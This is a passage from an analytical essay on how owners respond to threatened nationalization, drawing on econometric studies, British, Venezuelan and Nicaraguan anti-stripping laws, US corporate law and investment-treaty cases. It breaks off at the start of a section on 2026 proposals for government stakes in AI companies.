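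Which buyers can protect a firm from nationalization depends on how the law is worded. In Peru, President Alan García proposed on July 28, 1987, to nationalize the country's banks and insurers, and the law took effect in October. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Peru to Nationalize Banks Despite Opposition*, the state was to take all the shares of domestic commercial banks and sell 30 percent back to the public, with a limit of about $15,000 per family. Selling to friendly Peruvians beforehand would not have legally protected the shares, because the state would take them from whoever held them. A sale could still have made the takeover politically harder by giving more people something to lose.

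Selling to a foreign bank might have worked better, because the final law exempted foreign banks. It did stop them from opening new branches, according to Country Studies' *Peru Banking*. But the Los Angeles Times' *Peru Proposes Nationalization of Banks* reported that an official said in July that the plan was meant to include foreign banks. Owners would have had about ten weeks between the proposal and the law to find a foreign buyer, agree on a price and complete the sale, without knowing whether foreign banks would be exempt.

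Know-how takes longer to move than shares. An owner can assign a patent in a day, but engineers have to agree to relocate, and a new factory needs equipment, suppliers and customers who trust its products. These steps are also hard to hide from colleagues. Nexperia's own executives took their concerns about Zhang to court, which suspended him within weeks of the government's order. An owner who starts a slow transfer of technology may lose control of the company before finishing it.

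## Statistical studies of extraction, payouts and asset stripping

Unlike the case histories, statistical studies can include owners who faced a threat and kept their property. But seizures are too rare to supply much data, so researchers have mostly studied other threats, such as unstable governments, political violence, corruption and proposed laws. Their results are more useful here when the threat closely resembles a nationalization.

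### Insecure ownership, oil and forests

Bohn and Deacon tested their model of oil extraction on data from many countries. They circulated their results in 1997 and published a later version in the *American Economic Review* in 2000. The figures here are from the 1997 version.

They first needed to know how secure ownership was in each country. Nobody records this directly, so they inferred it from investment, assuming that people invest less where they may lose what they build. Using 3,225 yearly observations and allowing for income, schooling and trade, they estimated how a country's investment rate varied with its type of government and with how often it had revolutions, purges, assassinations, guerrilla warfare and constitutional changes. Parliamentary democracies invested 8.5 percentage points more of their national output than monarchies, which had the lowest rate. This is a large gap,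 given an average rate of about 16 percent. Each extra percentage point in the yearly frequency of revolutions went with 0.14 points less investment.

Bohn and Deacon combined these estimates into an index of ownership security and tested whether it predicted how countries used oil and forests. The table shows the differences in use associated with an index one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between countries.

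| Outcome | Observations | Difference where ownership was more secure |
|---|---|---|
| Oil wells drilled per year | 643 country-years | 46 percent more |
| Oil output as a share of known reserves | 687 country-years | 25 percent more |
| Change in forest cover, 1980 to 1985 | 71 countries | 2.3 percentage points more growth or less loss |

The forest figure is about half the average change over those five years. Insecure countries lost forest faster, but they both explored for oil and pumped it more slowly, as the model predicts for a resource that needs expensive equipment.

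The main weakness is that these results compare countries with one another. A country's type of government and its record of revolutions change slowly, so the index is hard to separate from other lasting differences between countries. When Bohn and Deacon compared each country only with itself in other years, the index no longer had a statistically significant effect on drilling or output.

The comparison could mislead, as Saudi Arabia shows. It is a monarchy, the type of government with the lowest security score, but it also has enormous oil reserves, so its low rate of extraction may have more to do with geology than with fear of losing the oil. OPEC's limits on output are another possible explanation. Bohn and Deacon controlled for those limits for the years 1974 to 1985. When they controlled for OPEC membership in every year, the estimated effect of security on output fell by nearly half.

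The index may also reflect things other than security. For example, countries with more purges invested more, the opposite of what we would expect if purges frighten investors. Bohn and Deacon suspect that purges reflect some unmeasured difference between Latin American and African countries.

Their more detailed results give some support to the opposite view, that a threat speeds up extraction. They examined 25 countries one at a time and found a clear link between security of ownership and the pace of extraction in seven. Less secure ownership went with slower extraction in four of these and faster extraction in the other three, Iran, Iraq and Oman. Ownership in those three was unusually insecure, and how secure it was changed a lot over time.

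Bohn and Deacon also replaced the index with its individual political components. Extraction was faster in democracies, as before, but also in countries with frequent assassinations, guerrilla warfare and constitutional changes away from democracy. They suggest that the type of government indicates how safe equipment is, while violent events indicate how safe the oil in the ground is. An index built from these separate estimates explained 40 percent of the variation in output, compared with 22 percent for the original. The improvement is weak support for their interpretation, because they fitted the new index to the same output data.

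### Attacks and state oil companies

Merrill and Orlando (2020), in *Oil at risk*, found that violence was associated with higher oil output in the Middle East and North Africa. They studied nine national oil monopolies from 1996 to 2014, using monthly output data and a database of terrorist attacks. They chose state monopolies because these companies, unlike multinationals, mostly can't respond to violence by moving elsewhere.

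Each additional attack in a month was associated with 0.24 to 0.27 percent more output, and the estimate was about the same 6, 9, 12 and 15 months later. At that rate, 50 more attacks a month would mean about 13 percent more oil. The number of deaths made no clear difference. The estimated effect was much larger for attacks on the government, at about 1.9 percent each, and was about 0.7 percent for attacks on the police. Merrill and Orlando expected this because these institutions protect the state's hold on its property.

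Much of the result may come from Iraq, which averaged 83 attacks a month, while Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates each averaged less than one a year. Iraqi output ranged from almost nothing to about twice its average during the study, so its recovery after the 2003 invasion could have coincided with rising violence without either causing the other. Merrill and Orlando repeated their analysis with indicators for periods of war, including one for Iraq alone, and the result held. But an indicator that only marks whether there was a war can't remove a trend that developed during it. The study also covers only nine companies, and with so few, this kind of analysis tends to make estimates look more precise than they are.

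A government under attack might also pump more because it needs money for soldiers or for subsidies that maintain public support. Merrill and Orlando tested for the influence of military spending and still found an effect, but the other motives are harder to rule out.

The threat in this study differs from nationalization because the state already owns the oil. Its rulers may lose it to whoever overthrows them, much like the ruler with a foreign bank account in the economic models. State companies in OPEC also often have idle wells because they have agreed to limit output, so they can respond to a threat by pumping more without first paying for equipment they might lose.

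The two oil studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. Bohn and Deacon mainly compared countries with long-standing reputations for security or insecurity, while Merrill and Orlando looked at changes over months. A country that has been risky for decades may have few wells and still pump harder from them when the danger increases. Bohn and Deacon's results for guerrilla warfare and for Iraq support this explanation, although the studies' agreement about Iraq is weaker evidence than agreement about countries with little in common would be.

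### Landowners who cut trees early

The best evidence that individual owners act before they lose their rights comes from forestry. In the 1980s, the US Endangered Species Act made it illegal to harm endangered animals on private land, and officials counted habitat damage as harm. Guidelines from 1985 required landowners to protect between 60 and 300 acres for each colony of red-cockaded woodpeckers on their land. By later estimates, providing 200 acres of mature pine cost an owner between $30,000 and $200,000 in lost timber, for which the government paid no compensation.

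These limits applied only once woodpeckers lived on the land. The birds usually nest in pines more than 70 years old, so owners could legally keep them away by cutting their trees sooner. A 1996 guide from the National Association of Home Builders described keeping land unsuitable for protected species as the "scorched earth" technique.

Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, tested whether landowners in North Carolina preemptively destroyed woodpecker habitat. They used surveys of 1,199 forest plots from 1984 and 1990. Owners had cut 385 of the plots between the two surveys. They measured the threat to each plot by counting the woodpecker colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles, because the birds can travel up to about 15 miles to find a new home.

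The estimated chance that an owner would cut a 50-year-old stand of trees was 44.1 percent if there were no woodpecker colonies within 15 miles, and 50.9 percent if there were 171, the average in the five counties with the most woodpeckers. The difference was similar for stands aged 30 and 70. Trees were also about 3.3 years younger when cut in areas with 171 colonies than in areas with seven.

Lueck and Michael think it more likely that a few owners cut much earlier than planned than that every owner cut slightly early, since the average cutting age would fall by three years if a tenth of owners cut at 40 years instead of 70. One North Carolina landowner, Ben Cone, lowered the age at which he cut his trees from 80 years to 40 to avoid attracting more woodpeckers.

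The number of woodpecker colonies within 5 miles of a plot had no statistically significant effect, although these colonies should have worried owners most. Lueck and Michael suggest that the law may already have stopped logging on some of the plots closest to colonies, which would hide early cutting on others.

A more serious problem is that the plots with the most woodpeckers nearby were concentrated in one region, the Sandhills. The study controls for timber value, site quality and tree species, but owners there may have cut early for some other local reason. Reverse causation is less of a worry because logging drives woodpeckers away, so heavily logged areas should have fewer of them, which would make early cutting harder to detect.

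Lueck and Michael (2004) found little evidence of early cutting in the 1990s. This fits the original explanation, because the rules became less costly for owners. A 1992 draft manual halved the acreage of old pine required for each colony, and in 1995 the government introduced the Safe Harbor program. According to News From The States, owners in the program must maintain a base number of woodpeckers, but if more arrive, they can remove those birds' nesting trees after giving officials 60 days' notice. They therefore have less reason to keep extra woodpeckers away. Another possible explanation is that the owners most inclined to cut early had already done so in the 1980s.

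The threat these landowners faced was like a seizure in that the government could take away much of the land's value without paying, and no one knew if or when it would. But the landowners kept the land itself, and those who cut early both sold the timber and prevented the restriction. Owners who expect nationalization can rarely prevent it by emptying the company, except in a model like Rodriguez Acosta's. Mature trees also need little new investment before they can be sold. For both reasons, the landowners probably had more to gain from acting early than the owners of an undeveloped oil field would.

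### Oil prices and an expected climate law

Economists have also studied owners who may lose the right to sell their product. If oil producers expect a law to limit fuel use in later decades, they should sell more oil now, which lowers today's price. This is called the green paradox, because a law meant to reduce emissions raises them before it takes effect.

Norman and Schlenker (2024), in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, tested this with the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped US greenhouse gas emissions and cut them by 83 percent by 2050. The House of Representatives passed the bill in 2009, but it never became law. On the betting market Intrade, people could buy a contract that paid a dollar if the United States set up an emissions trading system by the end of 2010. The contract's price in cents was therefore a rough estimate of the probability,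 and it ranged from 0 to 57 percent.

Norman and Schlenker compared daily changes in this price with daily changes in the price of oil for delivery 1 to 24 months ahead. They estimate that these oil prices would fall by 3.44 percent if passage went from having no chance to being certain. Their estimate is a fall of 7.08 percent when they use only the 26 days on which the probability moved by at least five percentage points.

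The evidence that news about the bill moved the oil price is fairly good. Most of the large changes in the bill's chances followed political negotiations that had been scheduled well in advance, so the day's oil price is unlikely to have caused them. Copper usually moves with the stock market about as much as oil does, but copper prices did not respond to the bill's chances. This counts against the idea that investors simply expected the bill to slow economic growth. Oil inventories also fell along with the price, as they would if people were consuming more.

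Oil prices also fell unusually far on two days of surprising legal news. In June 2015, a Dutch court ordered the Netherlands to reduce its emissions faster. In December 2006, newspapers reported that Justice Anthony Kennedy seemed to support the states suing the US Environmental Protection Agency over car emissions. Nobody knows how much these events changed the expected chance of stricter laws, so they help check the direction of the effect but not its size.

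Norman and Schlenker observe prices and infer how much more oil people would use, which is the study's largest weakness as evidence on early extraction. They estimate that passing the bill would have raised world oil consumption by 2 percent. This is roughly the 3.44 percent price fall multiplied by the demand response in their theoretical example, where a 1 percent fall in price raises consumption by 0.59 percent. They gave a range of 2 to 4 percent in another version of the paper. They also extrapolate to certain passage, well beyond the 57 percent probability that the betting market reached.

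Merrill (2018), which Norman and Schlenker summarize, examines companies' own decisions more directly. It found that American oil and gas companies sped up investment at their wells when climate bills came out of committee in Congress. This makes sense if the money lets a company pump oil sooner and the law is still years away, though one might expect a threat to discourage spending.

Owners' responses also depend on what they expect the law to restrict. *Climate Transition Risks and the Energy Sector* (Acharya, Giglio, Pastore and colleagues, 2025) finds evidence that expected carbon taxes and limits on new drilling have different effects on energy prices and energy companies' share prices. An owner who expects a tax has a reason to sell before it starts. A limit on new drilling reduces supply, so owners of existing wells may gain from higher prices and have less reason to hurry.

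Climate laws resemble nationalization mainly in that owners can read a bill and estimate its chances before it passes. But the Waxman-Markey bill would have reduced demand for every producer, in most cases decades later, without transferring the oil to anyone. If a government threatened a single company, that company's reaction could be much stronger than 2 percent and would not show up in a study of world prices.

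### Cash, dividends and debt

The evidence on payouts mostly concerns corrupt officials, who may demand money from a company without taking it over. In *Sheltering Corporate Assets from Political Extraction*, Caprio, Faccio and McConnell (2013) compared companies in 109 countries. Where corruption was worse, companies held less of their wealth in cash and other liquid assets, and spent more on dividends, plant, equipment and inventory combined. The paper's explanation is that owners put their money where officials cannot easily get it, and King, Loncan and Khan (2025) cite the study as evidence of this.

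Nationalization could affect firms quite differently from corruption. A corrupt official can demand cash from a company but can't easily take part of a factory. A government that nationalizes the company gets the factory too, and can probably take it more easily than money already paid to the owners. Buying machinery therefore protects the owners' money from corrupt officials but not from nationalization, while paying dividends protects it from both. Because the study's measure adds dividends to investment, a higher total doesn't show that owners took money out of the company.

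Comparing countries also makes it hard to isolate the effect of corruption. Companies in corrupt countries often have weaker courts, different taxes and less access to banks, all of which affect how much cash they hold. Studies within the United States avoid some of these differences, and some have found the opposite relationship.

*Does firm-level political risk affect cash holdings?* covers 5,424 American companies from 2002 to 2021. It finds that companies more exposed to political risk held more cash, whether or not they had trouble raising money. Most political risk in the United States comes from changes in regulation, taxes or public spending, and a company may save cash to get through them.

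Another American study tested the effect of corruption using a 2016 Supreme Court decision that overturned the bribery conviction of Bob McDonnell, a former governor of Virginia, and made similar cases harder to prosecute. *How a Supreme Court Anti-Bribery Decision Helped Create a Corporate Protection Racket* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) reports that the companies most affected by the expected increase in bribery then held more cash relative to their size, presumably to buy political protection. Regulated companies in areas with high corruption lost value overall, even though they benefited from weaker enforcement.

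This test has an advantage over comparisons of corrupt and honest places. Companies choose where to put their headquarters, and those that need little cash might be more willing to locate in corrupt areas, whereas a court decision changes the risk for companies already there. The motive for holding more cash still has to be inferred, because companies don't report how much they have set aside for bribes.

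These results suggest that a political threat's effect on how much cash a company holds depends on whether cash would help it deal with the threat. A company that can pay officials to leave it alone, or that expects a difficult few years, has a reason to keep money on hand. Cash is less useful against a government determined to take the company, unless the owners can spend it on lobbying or lawyers. The American findings make it unsafe to assume that every political threat leads to higher payouts, but they don't show that owners who expect nationalization would save more.

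Multinational companies can also limit their potential losses by changing how they finance their subsidiaries. *Capital Structure with Risky Foreign Investment* (Desai, Foley and Hines, 2008) compared foreign subsidiaries of the same American parent companies. Those in politically risky countries had more debt, and their parents were more likely to share ownership with local partners. A parent has less of its own money at stake if a government seizes a subsidiary financed mostly by outside lenders. Comparing subsidiaries of the same parent rules out many differences between companies as explanations, but politically risky countries may also have high inflation, limits on moving money abroad or other features that make borrowing attractive.

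Heavy borrowing of this kind is usually a precaution against general risk rather than early extraction. A subsidiary may have had the same amount of debt since it opened. There would be better evidence of early extraction if the subsidiary borrowed heavily and sent the money to its parent after a government announced a takeover. The difference matters when a government judges a company's conduct, because high debt just before a seizure may come from a decision the owners made many years earlier.

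King and colleagues study an even earlier decision. They ask whether the amount of cash a multinational holds affects whether it invests in a corrupt country at all. They argue that cash is easier to expropriate because it is hard to trace. A company that stays away for this reason protects itself, but it isn't taking value out of a threatened business.

### Asset stripping after communism

Asset stripping is harder to study than dividends because the people who do it usually want to hide it. Campos and Giovannoni (2006), in *The Determinants of Asset Stripping*, note that nobody had previously tried to model and measure it in economies moving away from central planning. They studied about 950 companies in five of these countries, where managers and politicians had kept control of large amounts of formerly socialist property.

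They argue that stripping depends on how profitable a company could be and how much influence it has over law enforcement. An earlier version, *Asset Strippers* (2003), used survey data from 1997 and treated a company's size as a sign of its political power. Size was one of the most important factors. Stripping also did not simply rise or fall with potential profits. One possible reason is that a company with very poor prospects has little worth taking, while one with excellent prospects may be worth more to its managers if they keep it running.

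A survey from one year can't establish whether power led companies to strip more assets or whether something else caused both. Size is also a crude measure of political influence, since a large company has more assets to take and more places to hide their removal.

Ownership in these countries was moving from the state to private hands, the reverse of nationalization. Managers often controlled assets they didn't own, so they could profit from stripping them even if no one threatened to take the company. The study is therefore better evidence about how the opportunity to strip assets affects managers than about how the fear of losing a company does. It suggests that when a government threatens to take over a company, the owners' ability to avoid punishment may matter as much as how likely they think the takeover is.

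### How closely the threats resemble nationalization

The studies differ in what the owners stood to lose and in whether they could see a particular event coming.

| Study | Threat to the owner | Specific event expected? | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bohn and Deacon | Losing property or income in any way | No | Drilling, oil output and forest cover |
| Merrill and Orlando | Losing control of oil through violence | No, though each attack has a date | Oil output |
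| Lueck and Michael | Limits on logging | Yes, but with no known date | Logging and the age of trees cut |
| Norman and Schlenker | Limits on future fuel use | Yes, a bill in Congress | Oil prices |
| Caprio and colleagues | Demands from corrupt officials | No | Cash, and investment plus dividends |
| Desai and colleagues | Political risk abroad | No | Debt and shared ownership |
| Campos and Giovannoni | None in particular | No | Asset stripping |

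None of these studies measures how owners respond to a nationalization they expect on a known date. Bohn and Deacon come closest, because their definition of expropriation includes outright seizure, but it also includes unexpected taxes, theft by private parties and unreliable courts. Their index can't separate a country whose government is about to take over the oil industry from one where contracts are generally hard to enforce.

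The forestry study is probably the best guide to what individual owners do when they can see a loss coming, because it tracks actual decisions about property and measures a risk that varied between owners under the same law. A large difference in risk raised the chance of cutting by only about seven percentage points over six years, so most owners apparently didn't change their plans. But the threat was uncertain, and an owner nearly sure of losing everything next month might act very differently.

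The research on payouts is weaker evidence for early extraction than the research on trees and oil. It shows that companies arrange their cash and debt differently in risky places, but not that owners paid themselves more after learning of a takeover. The findings on cash also conflict, and combining them would not give a reliable estimate of how much money owners would withdraw before a nationalization.

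A direct test would need a dated warning and similar companies that the government did not threaten. It would also need monthly or quarterly records of dividends, borrowing, asset sales and deals with related companies. Britain's aircraft and shipbuilding nationalization has a dated warning and more than three years of company accounts before the takeover, but dividends and transfers were limited, so the accounts would not show how much the owners might otherwise have taken out.

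## Laws and rulings aimed at stripping before a takeover

Governments have often tried to stop owners from taking value out before a nationalization. Some nationalization laws contain anti-dissipation clauses, which undo or penalize the removal of assets before the takeover. These clauses show that lawmakers feared asset stripping, but they are weaker evidence that it happened, because a careful drafter will guard against it even if nobody has tried it.

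### British nationalization acts

British owners usually had long warning of nationalization. The *Iron and Steel Act 1949* became law in November 1949, but the state did not take over the companies until February 1951. Without the Act's limit on dividends, the owners could have paid themselves the companies' money for nearly fifteen months.

The *Aircraft and Shipbuilding Industries Act 1977*, which Parliament passed in March 1977, also covered earlier transactions. It covered those involving factories, patents and contracts from an "initial date", which was July 31, 1974, for shipbuilders and November 4, 1974, for aircraft companies. It covered payments to shareholders from a later "safeguarding date", usually March 17, 1975. The state took over the shipbuilders on July 1, 1977, under the *Shipbuilding Industry Vesting Date Order 1977*, almost three years after their initial date.

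| What the company did | Covered from | What the state could do |
|---|---|---|
| Transferred a factory, shipyard, patent or know-how | Initial date | Demand it back from whoever held it, if the new state company needed it |
| Let a wholly owned subsidiary leave the group | Initial date | Take over the subsidiary too |
| Signed an unusual or imprudent contract likely to lose money | Initial date | Cancel whatever remained of the contract |
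| Paid a special dividend or gave assets to shareholders | Safeguarding date | Claim its loss, mainly from the directors |
| Paid ordinary dividends above a limit | Safeguarding date | Claim the excess from the directors |

An arbitration tribunal settled disputes. Claims over a special dividend were normally made against the directors who had approved it, even though the shareholders had received the money.

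To cancel a contract, the state had to show that the company could have foreseen a loss, and that the contract was either unusual and unnecessary for the business or made on terms that suggested "an unreasonable lack of prudence". Even then, the contract stood if the tribunal was satisfied that the company had not meant to defeat the Act. For contracts signed before the Act passed, the test was whether the company had meant to defeat "any provision which might reasonably have been anticipated". Lawmakers clearly expected owners to react to the bill, or even to the prospect of one.

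The Act needed strong clauses against stripping partly because it set an early valuation date, so leaving money in the company did not increase the shareholders' compensation. If a large majority of shareholders agreed, the government could approve a large payout on condition that their compensation was reduced. A deduction equal to the payout would have removed the reason to take the money out early.

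The clauses still left gaps. Labour had promised nationalization before the election of February 1974. This gave shipbuilders five months to move factories before the look-back began, and gave all the companies more than a year to pay special dividends, as far as other laws allowed. Factories outside the United Kingdom were exempt. The clauses on know-how covered only transfers by the company, so they could not bring back an engineer who had resigned.

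These laws also did little to stop owners from running a company down, because a company that stopped replacing its machines had made no transaction for a tribunal to reverse. Parliament passed the *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* when British Steel's Chinese owner seemed likely to close the company's blast furnaces. The Act deals with part of this problem by letting the government direct how a steel company uses its assets. American Legal Blogger's *UK passes emergency legislation to authorize public interest directions* (2025) explains that the government can use this power even if nobody is buying or taking over the company, as long as the assets may stop being used to make steel and the government thinks their continued use is in the public interest.

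The aircraft and shipbuilding companies traded normally until the takeover, but this doesn't show that the 1977 clauses worked, because the owners may never have planned to strip the companies.

### Venezuela's reversion law

Venezuela's 1971 law aimed to stop oil companies from running down their equipment before the state took it over. Many oil concessions were due to expire in the early 1980s, when the companies' equipment would pass to the state without compensation. Until then, the companies had to keep it in good working order. They could not sell, mortgage, dismantle or move it without written permission from the oil ministry, and registrars had to reject documents for unauthorized sales. The law also restricted companies' use of equipment they did not own, since a company that rented its pumps would have had no pumps to hand over.

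Venezuelan law required the oil companies to pay into a guarantee fund at the central bank, which the state could use to repair equipment in poor condition. According to the CIA's *Venezuela* (1972), a declassified intelligence memorandum, the companies estimated that this could cost them $45 million a year, about 11 percent of their 1970 net earnings. The state would refund whatever it did not need, but the law did not define "poor" condition. The CIA suggested that the fund might be a response to the companies' earlier disinvestment. The book value of American oil holdings in Venezuela had fallen from $2.4 billion to $1.8 billion between 1962 and 1967.

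The law required companies to maintain their equipment well but made doing so less profitable. A company whose concession ended in 1983 gained nothing if a pump lasted until 1990 instead, so it had a reason to do only as much maintenance as inspectors could enforce. Fines ran up to a million bolívares.

Companies also had to explore their concessions within three years or give up the unexplored areas. Drilling still kept falling before the takeover. By 1974 the president had appointed a commission to plan how the state could take control before the concessions expired, as he said in a speech at its swearing-in, *Palabras pronunciadas por el señor Presidente de la República*.

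Critics argue that such rules can hasten the flight they are meant to prevent. The evidence from Venezuela is mixed. The companies challenged the reversion law in court but didn't leave. In the three months from July 1971, Shell, Occidental and Mobil signed contracts to develop new oilfields at a cost of about $200 million. The CIA says companies were counting on "reasonable" enforcement, which President Caldera had privately promised.

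Their confidence collapsed in December, when Caldera decreed that they must keep exports near the record level of 1970. A company whose sales fell more than 10 percent short could lose half or more of its net earnings in penalties. Most companies cut back their investment plans. The decree also raised their taxes, so it is unclear how much of the reaction the quotas caused.

The CIA also predicted that Caldera might be tempted to enforce the quotas selectively, by fining a prominent company such as Creole, the largest producer, while making allowances for the others. Broad exemptions make this kind of selective enforcement easier.

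### Nicaragua's decapitalization decrees

In Nicaragua, the Sandinista government that took power in July 1979 could seize a company because its owners were stripping it, a practice it called decapitalization. In 1981 Envío, a magazine sympathetic to the government, described owners who left land unplanted, sold off cattle, took machinery abroad or falsified invoices to keep dollars outside the country. It cited an unofficial estimate that $80 million had left Nicaragua in a year.

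A first decree, from early 1980, achieved little because prosecutors had to prove that an owner had taken assets out of the country, and visible neglect of the land alone did not meet that test. Envío gives the example of Alfonso Ramos, whom newspapers accused of abandoning about 765 acres of coffee, dismissing 160 of 200 workers and moving machinery to Honduras while a bank financed the farm.

In August 1981 the governing junta replaced this decree with a much broader one, the *Ley para Prevenir y Combatir la Descapitalización Económica de la República* (1981). It covered false accounts, excessive commissions to related companies, excessive personal spending by owners, abandoning a company's management without good cause, and any other action that reduced a company's worth without justification. An owner could lose all or part of the company, and also personal property if the company's remaining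 assets were too small to revive it.

If the attorney general asked for a state administrator, the judge had to appoint one immediately, even before the state had filed a lawsuit. The owner then had eight days to respond. If the state comptroller's report supported the accusation, the owner had to disprove it. Workers could start the process with a complaint, and employers could not retaliate against them.

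Acting quickly helps a government stop an owner who could move machinery across the border overnight. But these rules also made it easy to take a company from an owner who had done nothing wrong. A bad harvest, a lack of spare parts or a fear of confiscation could reduce production, and the owner might have had only a few weeks to prove the cause.

The government sometimes acted without the courts. In July 1981, a few weeks before the new decree, the junta issued *Confiscación de Empresas* (1981), which confiscated a list of companies outright. The junta cited decapitalization and negligent inefficiency that workers had detected as its justification.

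The evidence of selective use is better for Nicaragua's other seizure powers. A companion law from July 1981 allowed the state to confiscate the property of Nicaraguans who stayed abroad for more than six months. The government applied it largely against its opponents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nicaragua Lifts Property Seizure Law; Opposition Assails Move as Insignificant*. In 1989 the state took the properties of three leaders of a coffee growers' union days after they spoke at a stormy meeting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sandinistas Seize All Properties of 3 Dissenting Coffee Growers*. The minister accused them of discouraging production, a charge close to decapitalization.

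Even Envío warned that a tougher law could frighten owners who were still investing. Private owners still held about 60 percent of the economy, so the government could not easily do without them. It is hard to tell whether the 1981 decree increased flight, because the owners also feared revolution, war and confiscation under other laws.

Nicaragua's government also tried to stop managers from leaving. A July 1979 decree made abandoning a private business a crime punishable by three months to two years of public service, according to an American court's *Opinion and Order* in a dispute over a seized steel company. The family that owned the company had already fled in June. A US appeals court later refused to give Nicaragua the company's money in the United States, stressing that the government had paid the owners nothing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Rejects Nicaragua's Claim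 on Steel Firm*. The family had been seeking a $420,000 refund from a Connecticut supplier. A state that pays compensation may therefore find it easier to recover assets abroad.

### What ordinary American law stops

American law has no general rule against taking value out of a company that the government may nationalize. The ordinary limits on such withdrawals mostly protect creditors and minority shareholders, so a solvent company has a lot of freedom.

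Fraudulent-transfer law lets creditors undo some payments. Under the Uniform Voidable Transactions Act, a model law that many states have adopted, they can do so if the company intended to "hinder, delay, or defraud" any creditor, even if the company was solvent. Creditors can also undo a payment without proving intent if the company received too little in return and afterward was insolvent, had unreasonably few assets for its business, or was taking on debts it could not expect to pay. A dividend brings the company nothing in return, so the dispute is usually about how much it had left. Creditors generally have four years to sue, while federal bankruptcy law has its own two-year look-back.

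Fraudulent-transfer law protects creditors, and a government considering a takeover is not a creditor unless the company owes it taxes, fines or loan repayments. If a company with $10 billion in cash and $1 billion in debts pays a $5 billion dividend, its lenders will almost certainly still get their money. The state would take over a company worth $5 billion less, but it probably could not use fraudulent-transfer law to recover the difference.

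Limits on dividends are also loose. In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, a board can pay dividends out of surplus, which is the company's assets minus its debts and its stated capital, an amount that is often tiny. In *Klang v. Smith's Food & Drug Centers* (1997), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a board to calculate surplus from the current value of the company's assets instead of the value in its accounts. A company without a surplus can still pay dividends out of profits from the current or previous year.

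Under Delaware law, directors who deliberately or negligently approve an unlawful dividend can be personally liable for six years after it is paid. They owe the money to the company, so a government that took it over could probably have the company sue the directors. But the government could recover the money this way only if the dividend was unlawful when the board approved it, and Delaware has no equivalent of the British rule against special dividends before a takeover.

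Directors also owe duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders. A board that pays cash to shareholders because it fears an uncompensated seizure may well be serving their interests. In *North American Catholic Educational Programming Foundation v. Gheewalla* (2007), the Delaware Supreme Court held that creditors can sue directors on an insolvent company's behalf for breach of these duties. Creditors of a solvent company, even one close to insolvency, must rely on their contracts and other laws.

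An earlier Delaware case, *Sinclair Oil v. Levien* (1971), concerned an oil subsidiary in Venezuela while the industry was cutting exploration. Sinclair owned about 97 percent of the subsidiary, which paid $108 million in dividends from 1960 to 1966, $38 million more than it earned. A minority shareholder sued, but the court allowed the dividends because they were within the legal limit and every shareholder had received a proportionate share.

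The same shareholder won on a different complaint. Sinclair had made the subsidiary sell its oil to another Sinclair company, which paid late and bought less than it had promised. Sinclair had to prove that not enforcing the contract was fair to the subsidiary, and could not. Delaware law therefore restrains tunneling much more than dividends, even when both weaken the company. Since 2025, it has been easier for controlling shareholders to protect such deals from challenge by getting approval from independent directors or minority shareholders.

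The case shows that an American parent company could legally take more out of a threatened subsidiary than the subsidiary earned. It is poor evidence that Sinclair feared nationalization, because the trial court found that Sinclair had wanted the dividends to meet its own need for cash.

These rules do not stop a solvent company from moving technology to a foreign subsidiary at a fair price, though export controls may. Congress could add a look-back clause to a nationalization law, but courts might not enforce a very long one. In *United States v. Carlton* (1994), the Supreme Court upheld a tax change that reached back a little over a year. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), it struck down a law that made a company pay for retired miners' health care because it had employed them decades earlier. A clause that reached back only to the bill's introduction would probably be safer than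 one covering many years.

### Moving ownership to gain treaty protection

Some owners reorganize a company to improve their compensation for a takeover, without taking any money out. Many investment treaties let foreign investors seek compensation from a government through an international tribunal. If the owner's country has no treaty with that government, a holding company in a third country that has one may give the owner access to it. Tribunals have accepted some of these reorganizations and rejected others, mainly because of their timing.

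In *Mobil v. Venezuela* (2010), Mobil had placed a Dutch holding company above its stakes in two Venezuelan oil projects, completing the change for Cerro Negro in February 2006 and for La Ceiba in November 2006. Venezuela had already raised royalties and taxes, and in February 2007 it decreed the nationalization of projects including Cerro Negro.

The tribunal accepted that Mobil had reorganized to gain protection under the Dutch treaty. It called this "a perfectly legitimate goal" for future disputes, but held that using a new holding company to bring an existing dispute under the treaty would be an abuse. It therefore agreed to hear Mobil's treaty claims about the nationalization, but not those about the earlier disputes over royalties and taxes.

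*Philip Morris v. Australia* (2015) was about cigarette packaging rather than a takeover. In April 2010 the Australian government announced that it would ban logos and branding on cigarette packs. Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company in February 2011, and the law passed in November. The company then claimed compensation under Australia's treaty with Hong Kong.

Philip Morris reorganized before Parliament passed the law, so the dispute did not yet exist. The tribunal still dismissed the case, holding that an investor abuses the system if it reorganizes to gain treaty protection when a specific dispute is foreseeable, meaning there is a reasonable prospect of the measure that would cause it. It found that Philip Morris had reorganized mainly to gain access to the treaty, and rejected the company's argument that it had done so for tax and other business reasons.

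The Philip Morris test is stricter than a test of whether a dispute has begun. A general fear of nationalization is probably not enough to make a reorganization abusive, but a government's announcement that it will take a particular industry probably is. Party manifestos and early drafts of bills fall between the two, and it is unclear whether they are enough. Mobil reorganized Cerro Negro about a year before the nationalization decree, while relations with the government were getting worse, and the Philip Morris test might have made that case harder to decide.

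Treaty protection can also be worth less than it first appears. A tribunal awarded Mobil about $1.6 billion in 2014, but a review committee annulled most of it in 2017, including the compensation for Cerro Negro.

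## The takeover proposals AI companies face in 2026

As of early December 2026, no law requires an American AI company to give the government shares. But in June alone, President Trump talked about federal stakes in AI labs, the Commerce Department restricted access to one lab's best models, and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825), which would take half of every large AI company. These threats differ in likelihood and in whether they give owners a reason to take value out early.

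### Talk of federal stakes

On June 5, Trump told reporters that he planned to discuss a partnership with AI companies that would give the American public "pieces" of them, according to the Miami Herald's *Trump signals interest in US owning stakes in top AI labs*. He did not explain how the government would acquire the shares or how many it would take.

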